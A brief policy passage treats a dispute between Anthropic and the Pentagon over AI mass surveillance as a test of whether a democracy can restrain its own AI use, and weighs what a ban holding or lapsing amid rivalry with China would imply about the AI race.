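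The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance is an early test of whether a democracy can restrain its own use of AI. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance and the ban held through a crisis with China, that would be good evidence that it matters which country wins the race. If the government set the ban aside to keep up with China, the speed of the race would seem to matter more than which country wins.
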